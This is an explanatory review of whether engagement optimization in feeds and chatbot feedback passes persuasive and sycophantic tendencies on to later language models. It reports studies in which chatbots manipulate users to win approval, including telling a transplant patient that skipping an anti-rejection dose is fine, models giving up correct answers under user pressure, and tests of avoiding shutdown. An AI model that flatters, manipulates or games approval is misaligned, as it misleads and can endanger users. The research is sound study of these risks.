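# Do systems optimized for engagement pass persuasive tendencies on to later AI models?

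## How engagement systems and foundation models are trained

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees, and in what order. Social networks, video sites and online shops use them, and advertising systems work similarly. Their operators usually tune them to increase measured behavior such as clicks, reactions, time spent or return visits, a practice known as engagement optimization. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The two technologies developed separately, but they now share data, and some of the same companies work on both. They sometimes overlap in products as well, since a company can tune a chatbot for return visits just as it tunes a feed.

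Training a system to win reactions might give it a persuasive disposition, meaning a standing tendency to win a person's agreement, approval or continued attention without being asked to. This differs from the ability to persuade, which a model might use only on request. Sycophancy is a common form of the disposition, in which a model agrees with, flatters or validates a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Manipulation is more serious, and involves influencing a person in ways that bypass or exploit their judgment, such as deceiving them or playing on a weakness. A later model inherits a persuasive disposition if an earlier system's engagement optimization caused the model to have it, or to have it more strongly than it otherwise would. For that to happen, something has to pass from one kind of training into the other.

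### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, makes a convenient specimen because it publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed. In the notes to its May 2026 release, X (2026) describes the process. The system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from a search across everyone else's. It drops duplicates, blocked authors and posts the user has already seen. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, then takes in the user's recent history and estimates, for each remaining post, how likely this user is to like it, reply, repost it, linger on it, follow its author, and so on through a list that also includes muting, blocking and reporting. A weighted sum turns these estimates into one number:

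$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

The system adjusts some scores, then puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. According to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which explains the code, each additional post by the same author counts for less than the one before, and the system multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75.

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, listed the weights as 0.5 for a like, about 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for a copied link. A report to the moderators had a weight of −234.

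Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the transformer gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and gives post B 4% and 3%. Post A scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Post B scores 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17 and ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If post B also has a 0.1% chance of being reported, its score falls by 0.234 and it ranks below A. The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of past reactions, which is why *A Like Is Worth 0.5* rejects the popular claim that a single report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their predicted probabilities would barely affect the score without a very large weight.

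X's feed can favor flattery or outrage even if nobody at X writes a rule favoring them. X reports that it has removed every hand-engineered feature, so the transformer can use any property of a post that correlates with replies. The objective specifies which user behavior to increase, but not how to increase it. This is the reason to suspect that engagement optimization produces persuasive tendencies, but it isn't proof, because posts may earn replies by being interesting.

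Platforms also change their ranking weights frequently, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted of an earlier code release. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the code, reports that a little over three months after the August release, the weight on a like was 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. Mick also found new labels that would remove reply points from posts that fish for replies, though one switch is missing from the public code and X may not have turned the penalty on. "Optimized for engagement" therefore describes a compromise that companies keep adjusting.

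A textbook ad system multiplies the predicted chance of a click by what the advertiser will pay for that click, and shows the ads with the highest product. Elon Musk promised in January 2026 to publish the code that recommends both ordinary and advertising posts on X, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The May release includes a module that decides where ads appear in the feed.

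The system bases its next predictions on what people do with the posts they see. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong et al., 2024) argues that standard designs treat users' tastes and the supply of content as fixed, when the recommender is changing both. In the paper's toy example, a user's attention span halves at each step and then increases by the quality of the last video, while watch time equals attention span times quality. If quality stays at 1, attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If quality then drops to one half, watch time falls immediately to 1 and continues to decline toward 0.5 as attention span shrinks. An operator who measured only the first step would underestimate the damage. Creators also respond by changing what they make, which matters more here because their work includes text.

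### How developers make a foundation model

Pretraining comes first and, for most models so far, has taken most of the computing. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large corpus, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model from Meta's Llama family. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it gives George W. Bush and then continues with other officeholders, executive orders and the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an unusually open model from the Allen Institute for AI, divides this phase into pretraining proper, a "midtraining" stage and an extension to longer texts. A base model can reproduce whatever ways of addressing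 readers are common in its corpus.

All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant. It normally starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, but developers now apply it only to the answers in a set of example conversations. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 system that set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, which Lambert describes as written primarily by other models, including GPT-4o. A model that writes training data for another is called the teacher, and the model trained on that data is called the student. The student imitates unwanted habits in the examples as well as useful ones. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that some model-written instructions were associated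 with odd behavior, such as opening answers with "As an AI language model...", and that the developers filtered those instructions out of the data for two of their models.

Examples show a model one acceptable answer. They do not show it which of two acceptable answers people like better, and for that developers collect preference data: records of which of two answers someone preferred, or of whether someone liked an answer. From these they train a reward model, usually a language model whose output they have replaced with a single number, the score. The standard training loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

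$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $r$ the score, and $\sigma$ the function that converts any number into a probability. Training raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the adjustment is largest where the reward model ranks them in the wrong order. When the scores are equal, the model assigns a 50% probability to the chosen answer being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13.

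The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores and has no term for truth. Accuracy raises an answer's score to the extent that the people comparing answers notice and prefer it. Any other trait that regularly distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, such as length, warmth, or agreement with the user, can raise the score in the same way.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The assistant writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the score is only a stand-in for what people want, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

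$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The assistant being trained is $\pi$, the model it started from is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far their outputs have diverged. A smaller $\beta$ lets training move the assistant further from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to raise its score, even where the score is wrong.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. It uses the same Bradley-Terry loss, but with a ratio of probabilities in place of the reward model's score. This matters for inheritance because RLHF leaves behind a reward model that another team could reuse, whereas DPO leaves only the data and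 the finished assistant.

Newer recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a math answer is right or code passes its tests, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* lists SFT first, then DPO, then this stage. Other developers train several specialist teacher models and merge their skills into one student model. According to Lambert, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had nine teachers. Leading companies do not publish their full recipes, so outsiders can trace every part of the training only in the open models.

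### Where a like could end up

Likes on online content can influence the training of language models in three ways. First, they affect what people write. X's ranking model uses a person's past likes to choose which posts to show them. Across many readers, predicted likes help determine which posts spread, and creators who want an audience write more of what spreads. When a developer later collects this text for pretraining, it carries the influence of the likes even if the like counts aren't included. Second, a developer can filter by popularity, keeping well-liked pages and discarding the rest. Third, a developer can use likes directly as preference labels. If two people have answered the same question, and one answer got many likes and the other got none, the developer can treat the pair as chosen and rejected answers and use it to train a reward model or run DPO.

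According to X, its engineers ported the code for its feed-ranking model from Grok-1, a language model by Musk's company xAI. That transfer moved code from the language model to the feed, so it did not pass anything learned from likes back to Grok.

### Where a thumbs-up could end up

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer reaches model training by a shorter path. Meta has documented one such path in detail, for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company logs the reaction, filters the conversations for privacy and safety, and then trains a classifier, typically a small Llama model, to predict from a conversation and an answer whether the user will give a thumbs-up. A second classifier predicts whether the user will write again within ten minutes.

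These predictions help to select training data. For each user message, Meta picks the most suitable model from a pool of candidates. That model writes several answers, a scoring model rates them, and the best one goes into the SFT set if its score is high enough. The thumbs-up therefore affects the next model indirectly, by shaping a classifier that helps to pick the text the model imitates. Meta tried other signals, including "love" reactions and thumbs-down, but kept only these two for choosing data because they performed most reliably.

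Nie and colleagues found users' reactions too noisy to use as the main reward, so they relied chiefly on a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the choices of paid annotators. The annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, so the reward model still favored engagement even without users' reactions. The company then tested each new version on live users for a week, comparing how regularly people engaged and how much those who engaged did so. The version it released produced the conversations for the next round. Training restarted from Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1, so mostly data and reward models passed from one version to the next.

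Developers can also train a general assistant more directly on users' reactions, as OpenAI did when it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o. The influence of these reactions can spread beyond the original product if another team adopts the reward model, a developer trains another model on the tuned chatbot's answers, or users post those answers on public pages that are later crawled for training data.

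### Five possible routes

An engagement-optimized system could therefore influence a later foundation model in five ways:

- Web text: feeds shape what people write and share online, and developers pretrain models on it.
- Preference data: developers turn users' reactions into labels for training reward models or for DPO.
- Reused reward models: a team takes a reward model built on engagement and uses it to train a different model or to filter that model's data.
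- Model-written text: a chatbot tuned for engagement writes the answers from which a student model learns.
- Teams: staff, metrics and business goals move from engagement products to foundation models, with or without any data.

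## What would count as passing a persuasive disposition on

Likes can enter a training set without changing how the model treats users, and a chatbot can flatter its users for reasons unrelated to likes. Finding likes in the training data or flattery in the model is therefore not enough to show that a persuasive disposition was passed on. Showing that requires a fairly strict definition of a persuasive disposition and a way to find out where a given model got it.

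### Disposition and skill

If a user asks for the strongest possible case for a four-day week and the chatbot writes a superb one, it has shown persuasive skill. Suppose instead that the user only asks which countries have tried a four-day week. The chatbot lists them, calls the question unusually perceptive, and promises a surprising detail if the user writes back. A chatbot that regularly adds such unrequested compliments and teasers has a persuasive disposition, even if it does so clumsily and users find it irritating. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable chatbot behavior, has a checklist of such hooks, including cliffhangers, loose threads that give users a reason to return, and guilt about the user's absence. The checklist makes an exception where the user asked for a chatty companion. That seems right, because a hook the user asked for is poor evidence of what the model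 does by default.

A model's willingness to persuade when instructed doesn't show that it tends to persuade unprompted. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) told models to argue for a range of claims, some of them appalling, and counted the attempts whether or not they worked. A model that follows every such instruction may still never try to change the opinions of a user who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

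Published persuasion scores tend to mix how well a model persuades with how willing it is to try. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models and compared the rankings. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the eight reliable tests agreed at only 0.25 on average. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. The researchers scored refusals as zero, and models that refused some tasks but accepted others lowered the agreement by about a quarter. A low score can therefore mean a model argued badly or declined to argue, and neither directly shows what it does when nobody asks it to persuade.

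In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model used manipulation separately from whether it changed people's minds. In a study with 10,101 participants, they gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a position to promote. When they told it to use tactics such as guilt and fear, 30.3% of its replies on public policy contained at least one manipulative cue. When they gave it a covert goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive, the share was 8.8%. Yet the two versions changed people's minds about policy at rates that did not differ significantly. Even the 8.8% is not a clean measure of disposition, since the model was still instructed to persuade.

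A definition of persuasive disposition can also be too broad. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday conversations and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 model replies, most often an appeal to logic. They found one in 63.4% of human comments on the same Reddit posts, though they sampled only the ten most upvoted comments on each post, so the human benchmark reflects popular comments. If giving reasons counts, every chatbot has a persuasive disposition and the question is no longer interesting. The disposition isn't always a fault either, since a model that argues a user out of a false belief is also trying to win agreement. The worrying part is whatever a model does to get agreement, approval or attention beyond what an accurate and useful answer needs.

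### Warmth, sycophancy and manipulation

Warmth and sycophancy are different, but training a model to be warm can also make it more sycophantic. An answer such as "I'm sorry it's been such a hard week, but no, the Earth isn't flat" is both warm and honest. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define warmth as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions. They fine-tuned five models on friendlier rewrites of ordinary answers. The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by about 7 percentage points on average and 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. They also fine-tuned three of the models on curt versions of the same conversations. These cold models mostly did as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the errors.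 An engagement system that selected only for friendliness might therefore make a later model sycophantic even if it supplied no sycophantic examples.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2021 description of sycophants as people who will do whatever makes someone happy in the short term. That describes a motive, which is hard to observe in a model. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that an annotator can apply to a transcript. An answer is sycophantic if the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope, the answer moves toward it, and the move reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. Suppose a user says how proud they are of a business plan that has no customers in it, and the chatbot says it is ready for investors. That answer meets all three conditions, and it still would if every sentence were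 true and the chatbot had only left out the obvious objection. The rule misses a chatbot that opens every reply with a compliment whatever the user says, which most people would also call flattery, and Li, Barry and colleagues have tried it on only 48 items.

Manipulation is harder to pin down. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort the competing definitions along four axes:

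- Incentive: influencing the person would raise the system's reward in training.
- Intent: the system acts on that incentive in a systematic way, as if planning, rather than by chance. This implies nothing about an inner life.
- Covertness: the person does not realize how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off.

They think manipulation probably has to be covert, because someone who knows about the influence has been either persuaded, if they accept it, or coerced, if they don't. Manipulation does not require falsehood. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can list recent crashes that really happened. Whether manipulation must be harmful is more disputed. Akbulut and colleagues hold that it always does some harm, because it undermines a person's reasoning even when it fails to change their mind, whereas Carroll and colleagues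 allow that some manipulation may be beneficial.

For example, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. A simulated transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The trained chatbot told the patient to trust their gut and said that one dose would surely make little difference. This is also sycophancy, which overlaps with manipulation whenever a chatbot gets around someone's judgment by agreeing with them.

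A test for inheritance needs behavior that recurs reliably under stated conditions. It does not need to show intent, the hardest of the four axes to establish in a neural network.

### The five premises

Carroll and colleagues stress that an incentive to manipulate does not show that a system manipulates. Training may be too short, the data too thin, the model too weak. The same caution applies to inheritance, where more steps lie between the incentive and the behavior. The claim needs five premises:

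1. Selection: engagement optimization favors persuasive material or conduct over the alternatives.
2. Entry: some of that material, or the signal behind it, gets into a later model's training.
3. Uptake: training on it shifts the later model's dispositions.
4. Survival: the shift lasts through all later training, up to the model that people use.
5. Difference: the shift would not have come about anyway.

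All five have to hold along at least one route. If each had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all five held.

Researchers could test for selection by comparing what a feed promotes with what the same users would see under another ranking, or by comparing a chatbot before and after tuning for reactions. The premise would fail if the promoted posts were merely clearer, funnier or more useful. The spread of clickbait is inconclusive evidence. As Carroll and colleagues note, it is consistent with recommenders having learned to exploit sensational wording, but ordinary supply and demand probably contributes. Averages across users can also hide selection. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned to manipulate even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward manipulation, and behaved properly with everyone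 else.

Data lists, training code and companies' own accounts can establish that material from an engagement-optimized system was used to train a later model. Meta's account of its character chatbots, for example, establishes this for thumbs-up data. Proof that a developer excluded such material would refute the claim for that model, but a developer's silence is little evidence either way.

Testing for uptake requires an experiment. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about a thousand truthful persuasive arguments about harmless subjects. They then had it talk with simulated users who doubted various claims, without instructing it to persuade them. On conspiracy theories, the share of first replies that argued for the theory rose from 23% to 59%. On controversial subjects such as abortion, the share hardly changed. Persuasion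 had spread well beyond the subjects of the training data, which supports the premise, but the test was extreme because the fine-tuning data contained only persuasion. If a model trained on a large and varied corpus with a realistic share of persuasive text showed no such effect, that would count heavily against uptake through web text.

The best evidence on whether a persuasive disposition would survive post-training comes from an experiment on a related subject. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in how much text about AI they were trained on and how that text portrayed AI. They tested each model on choices between a well-behaved and a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding shutdown, then put all the models through identical post-training. Afterward, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and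 harmless behavior, the model trained on extra stories about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI also did better than the ordinary model after post-training, though it had done worse before. Post-training can preserve, shrink or reverse a shift, so measuring a disposition in the base model doesn't establish whether the finished product will have it.

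The difference premise is the easiest to forget. Most experiments compare a model that received some training input with one that didn't, which tests uptake. They don't show whether the finished product would have flattered people just as much without any engagement data, because raters like agreement or because ordinary text is full of politeness. If it would have, it didn't inherit the tendency, even if the other four premises are true.

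### Twin models

Imagine two models with the same architecture, size, training order and random seeds. The developers of the first, $M$, use whatever they normally use. From the second, $M'$, they remove every input that engagement optimization has shaped by any of the five routes, from posts that a feed promoted to design decisions that followed a usage metric. Let $D$ be the share of ordinary conversations in which a model shows a given behavior, say unearned praise, without anyone having asked for it. Then

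$$\text{inherited part} = D(M) - D(M')$$

If $M$ gives unearned praise in 30% of conversations and $M'$ in 22% (invented figures), $M$ inherited 8 percentage points, and the other 22 have other sources. If both score 30%, $M$ inherited nothing, however many likes it was trained on. This comparison gives an amount, which answers the question better than a yes or no.

One objection is that models may have no stable persuasive tendency to measure. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ranked six models by how often they manipulated in each of five settings. The rankings were almost unrelated across settings, with an average correlation of 0.055, and the most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. Any single correlation is very noisy with only six models, and the prompts permitted manipulation, so the rankings partly reflect willingness.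 Still, an average so close to zero is hard to reconcile with a single general trait. The twin comparison still works, because it compares two models on the same task. But $D$ has to be defined for a specific task, and a difference in how the twins give personal advice would be no reason to expect a difference in how they sell.

Building the twins would be hard. Tice and colleagues came fairly close for text about AI by filtering out documents on the subject, 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeating some of the remaining text to fill the gap. The base model's misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model far smaller than commercial ones, so three pairs of twins would need about 120,000 hours. A blocklist of words can find documents about AI, but no such list exists for posts that spread because of a ranking formula,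 and deleting popular posts would also delete a good deal of clear, well-liked explanation. A careful experimenter would therefore want a third model, trained with the same amount of equally well-written text removed.

A deeper difficulty is deciding what "removed" means. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the absence of a recommender would mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, or no platform at all. People who had never competed for likes would have written different posts, and nobody can train a model on posts that don't exist. Deleting the existing posts tests something narrower. The twin test is therefore most precise for thumbs-up labels and reward models, which a developer can remove from the pipeline as files. It is vague for web text and even vaguer for a team's habits.

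Removing the inputs one at a time can also mislead. If thumbs-up labels and chatbot-written answers both push a model toward flattery, removing only one may change little, so neither would appear to be a cause. The thought experiment therefore removes all the inputs at once.

### Four hard cases

Meta tuned a model on records of which ads people clicked, so that model learned from engagement data. So far, though, it has shown only a skill, which is writing persuasive ads when advertisers ask for them. This would become a disposition if the model, or an assistant built from it, started selling things to people who had come for something else. The results of Chang and colleagues make that more plausible than it sounds. Researchers could check by testing the model outside advertising and comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained on ordinary ad copy without the click records, since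 ad copy alone might have the same effect.

An assistant that flatters because paid raters liked flattery has a persuasive disposition, but it did not inherit it. An otherwise identical assistant trained without any engagement-derived input would flatter just as much. The disposition would count as inherited if the company told its raters to prefer engaging answers and kept the versions that raised usage, as Meta did with its characters, because the raters' judgments would then be a proxy for measured user behavior.

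Two labs that independently adopt the same usage target may end up with chatbots that sound alike, down to the closing question that invites another message. The similarity comes from the shared target, not from inheritance, because the second lab's chatbot would be the same even if the first lab had never made anything. Each lab's next model may still inherit from that lab's previous one. And if the second lab's managers brought the target with them from a feed they used to run, the adoption was not independent, and the inheritance came through people. Comparing the finished chatbots cannot distinguish these histories, but dated records of who chose the target, and why, might.

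The last case is a model trained on another chatbot's transcripts. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train students on harmless-looking answers from two teachers, one of which gave in to user pressure far more often than the other. When the more sycophantic teacher's answers were labeled as preferred, the student abandoned correct answers under pressure 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped. A teacher's sycophancy can therefore reach a student. Whether that counts as inheritance depends on how the teacher became sycophantic, which Blank and colleagues did not set out to trace. The twin test would have to start with the teachers here, training one with engagement data and one without, then training a separate student on each teacher's answers and comparing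 the students.

### How much weight each kind of evidence deserves

Controlled training experiments provide the strongest evidence, because the researcher changes one factor and holds the rest constant. However, their conditions can differ greatly from those of real products. Williams and colleagues, for example, used language models to simulate users, and the simulated users' approval was easier to win by harmful means than most people's would be.

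Documented product incidents come next, and they involve real users and real training runs. They are strongest as evidence when the company reports what it changed and what happened when it reversed the change. But companies rarely change one thing at a time. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, combined a new thumbs-up reward with several other revisions.

Correlations are weaker evidence than both. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may both write romantically and stay longer.

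Press reporting ranks last because it often relies on unnamed sources and seldom includes the training details needed to show a cause. But the ranking varies by premise. An experiment can show that thumbs-up data would make a model sycophantic, but not that a particular company used such data. To establish entry, a leaked planning document published in a newspaper may be better evidence than the best-run experiment. For targets that managers carry from one product to another, it may be the only evidence.

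## How much sycophancy ordinary text and human raters already produce

Chatbots would flatter people to some extent even if nobody had ever built a feed or a thumbs-up button. Base models learn from text in which people defer to professors and humor their friends. Post-training then relies on raters to compare answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. In the twin-model comparison, this flattery is the unearned praise that $M'$ would still give. Nobody has built $M'$, so the amount is unknown. But researchers have measured how sycophantic open models are at successive stages of training, and how much raters and users prefer agreement.

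Studies disagreed for years about how much sycophancy each stage of training produces. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews this history. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions the user stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in the larger base versions of PaLM, a Google model, and found that post-training on instructions increased it. The same year, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the Perez tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. All of these models are long out of date, but the disagreement continued after they were replaced.

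### Firmness and influence

Yao and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. A model changes its answer when a suggestion outweighs its initial confidence, so the count mixes the suggestion's influence with that confidence. They measured the two separately in 13 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at particular points in its training. The checkpoints had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 (which starts from the Llama 3.1 base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

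Each checkpoint answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets, with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B." The researchers read off the probability that the model gave each letter. The *gap* is the lead of the model's own answer $a$ over the suggested answer $x$, and the *push* is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

$$\text{gap} = \log p(a) - \log p(x), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

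Counting changed answers can make one model look more resistant to a user's suggestion than another, even when the suggestion shifts both models' log-odds equally. Suppose the right answer is C and the user suggests B. Before the suggestion, a base model gives C a probability of 60% and B 20%, so the log-odds of C over B are log 3, or about 1.1. If the suggestion lowers the log-odds by 1.5, they fall to −0.4 and the model prefers B. A post-trained version starts with C at 96% and B at 1%, or log-odds of about 4.6. The same reduction leaves them at 3.1, so this model still prefers C by about 21 to 1.

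The real checkpoints resembled this example. Post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's top answer over the runner-up by between 2 and 20, while accuracy on three of the four datasets moved by only a few points. How strongly a given suggestion pushed the model varied much less. When a claim came before the question, finished models therefore changed their answers less often than base models, though they did not give the claim less weight. The larger lead also makes them less likely to correct a wrong answer when the user is right.

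### Claims in the prompt

Yao and colleagues tested 40 sentences that named an option, varying who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how strongly they put it. They ranked the sentences by how much they moved the models. A professor's statement moved the models more than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time," and the user's own insistence moved them more than the professor's statement did. The researchers took ten such pairs of sentences and checked, on all four datasets, whether each base model and the finished model built from it ranked the pair in the same order. The order matched in 196 of 200 checks.

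Models therefore defer to a claim in the prompt before any rater has seen an answer, but only weakly. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, yet it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement, apparently because mentioning a letter makes that letter likelier. In the base models, a professor's statement or the user's opinion added only about 1 to the effect of a bare mention. Post-training raised this to between 2 and 4 in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and left it roughly unchanged in the models built on Llama 3.1. Models learn to rank sources in pretraining, but in three of the five lineages most of the weight they give a credible source comes from post-training.

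Sycophancy persists in larger base models. In Qwen2.5's base models, a plain statement of the user's opinion had a push of between 1.4 and 2.8 at every size from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest of these models gave the user's opinion more weight than the professor's, and the largest did the opposite, which doesn't fit well with the idea that more pretraining simply produces more flattery.

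### Objections in conversation

The pattern changes when the model has already answered and the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." This reply gives no reason and suggests no alternative, so it is poor grounds for changing an answer. Yao and colleagues could measure only three base models here, because the OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. The Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models gave up at most 20% of their correct answers at every level of firmness, and the Qwen2.5 base model exceeded 20% only on answers it held less firmly. All three gave up almost none of the correct answers they held most firmly. The finished models gave up more than half of their loosely held correct answers, and between 6% and 52% of the fifth they held most firmly.

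Models switched answers even more often when the user named a wrong alternative. When the user replied "I think the answer is B," post-trained models switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with only 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. In OLMo 2, Mistral and Llama 3.1, holding an answer firmly barely reduced switching. The post-trained Qwen2.5 model was the exception. It switched on only about a quarter of its firmest answers and resisted the user better than its base model did. Post-training evidently doesn't have to produce this behavior. Base models can also show it, since Llama 3.1's switched on about half of its answers regardless of firmness.

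Tülu 3 gave in to bare objections most readily after SFT, before its developers had trained it on any preference data, and DPO then reduced the problem. This does not fit easily with the usual explanation, that raters' approval teaches models to give in. In OLMo 2, the rate of giving in rose at every stage. Raters' preferences cannot have acted directly on Tülu 3 during SFT, but they may have acted through the data, if the models that wrote most of the SFT examples passed on habits from their own preference training. This is a conjecture, since Blank and colleagues found transfer from teacher to student through DPO, which does not show that SFT has the same effect.

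These results come from fairly small models giving one-letter answers in two-turn conversations, and a model that reasons at length before replying may behave differently. They also conflict with a finding by Genadi and colleagues, as reported by Yao and colleagues, that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half of their answers when challenged.

### A dissenting measurement

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give pretraining a much smaller role in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They compared the base and finished versions of five models using seven misleading cues, including a suggestion from the user, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. In four of the five families, the base model made only 0.2% to 4% as many switches from the right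 answer to the suggested wrong one as the finished model did. Llama 3.1's base model switched 11 times, and its finished version about 5,950 times.

The conflict can't be explained entirely by Gupta and colleagues' decision to count changed answers, which is the explanation Yao and colleagues give. Extra firmness should make finished models change their answers less often than base models, but Gupta and colleagues found the opposite in four of five families. Their counts include only questions a model got right without the cue, so a base model that struggled with the format would have had fewer correct answers that could change. But for OLMo 2 they also report a rate, which rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. The choice of cues probably matters more. Only following the user's suggestion is sycophancy in the ordinary sense, and a model could follow wrong worked examples without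 deferring to anybody.

Their analysis of the base models' activations, the numbers passing through the network, narrows the disagreement. They tested whether these activations could predict which questions the finished model would get wrong under pressure from a cue, such as a user's suggestion. Because those questions might simply be harder, they repeated the test without the cue. For most cues, the prediction scored nearly the same either way. For a user's suggestion, it scored 0.70 with the cue and 0.54 without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The base models' activations apparently reflected the user's opinion, even though the models rarely acted on it in these tests.

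Qwen2.5 was the exception. Its base model switched answers about 5,580 times, compared with 3,680 for the finished version. Gupta and colleagues point out that its developers used earlier Qwen chat models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. The base model could have picked up assistant habits that way, though comparing finished checkpoints cannot test this. If it did, a base model is no longer reliable evidence of what ordinary human text teaches.

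### Sycophancy early in pretraining

A model might learn what sycophancy looks like well before it shows any tendency to be sycophantic. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for this knowledge in 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model. They described a character with a given trait and had the model continue the text, then did the same for a character with the opposite trait. After discarding continuations that were incoherent or out of character, they took the difference between the model's average activations in the two sets, which they call a persona vector. Adding a sycophantic persona vector to the activations while the model writes should make its output more sycophantic.

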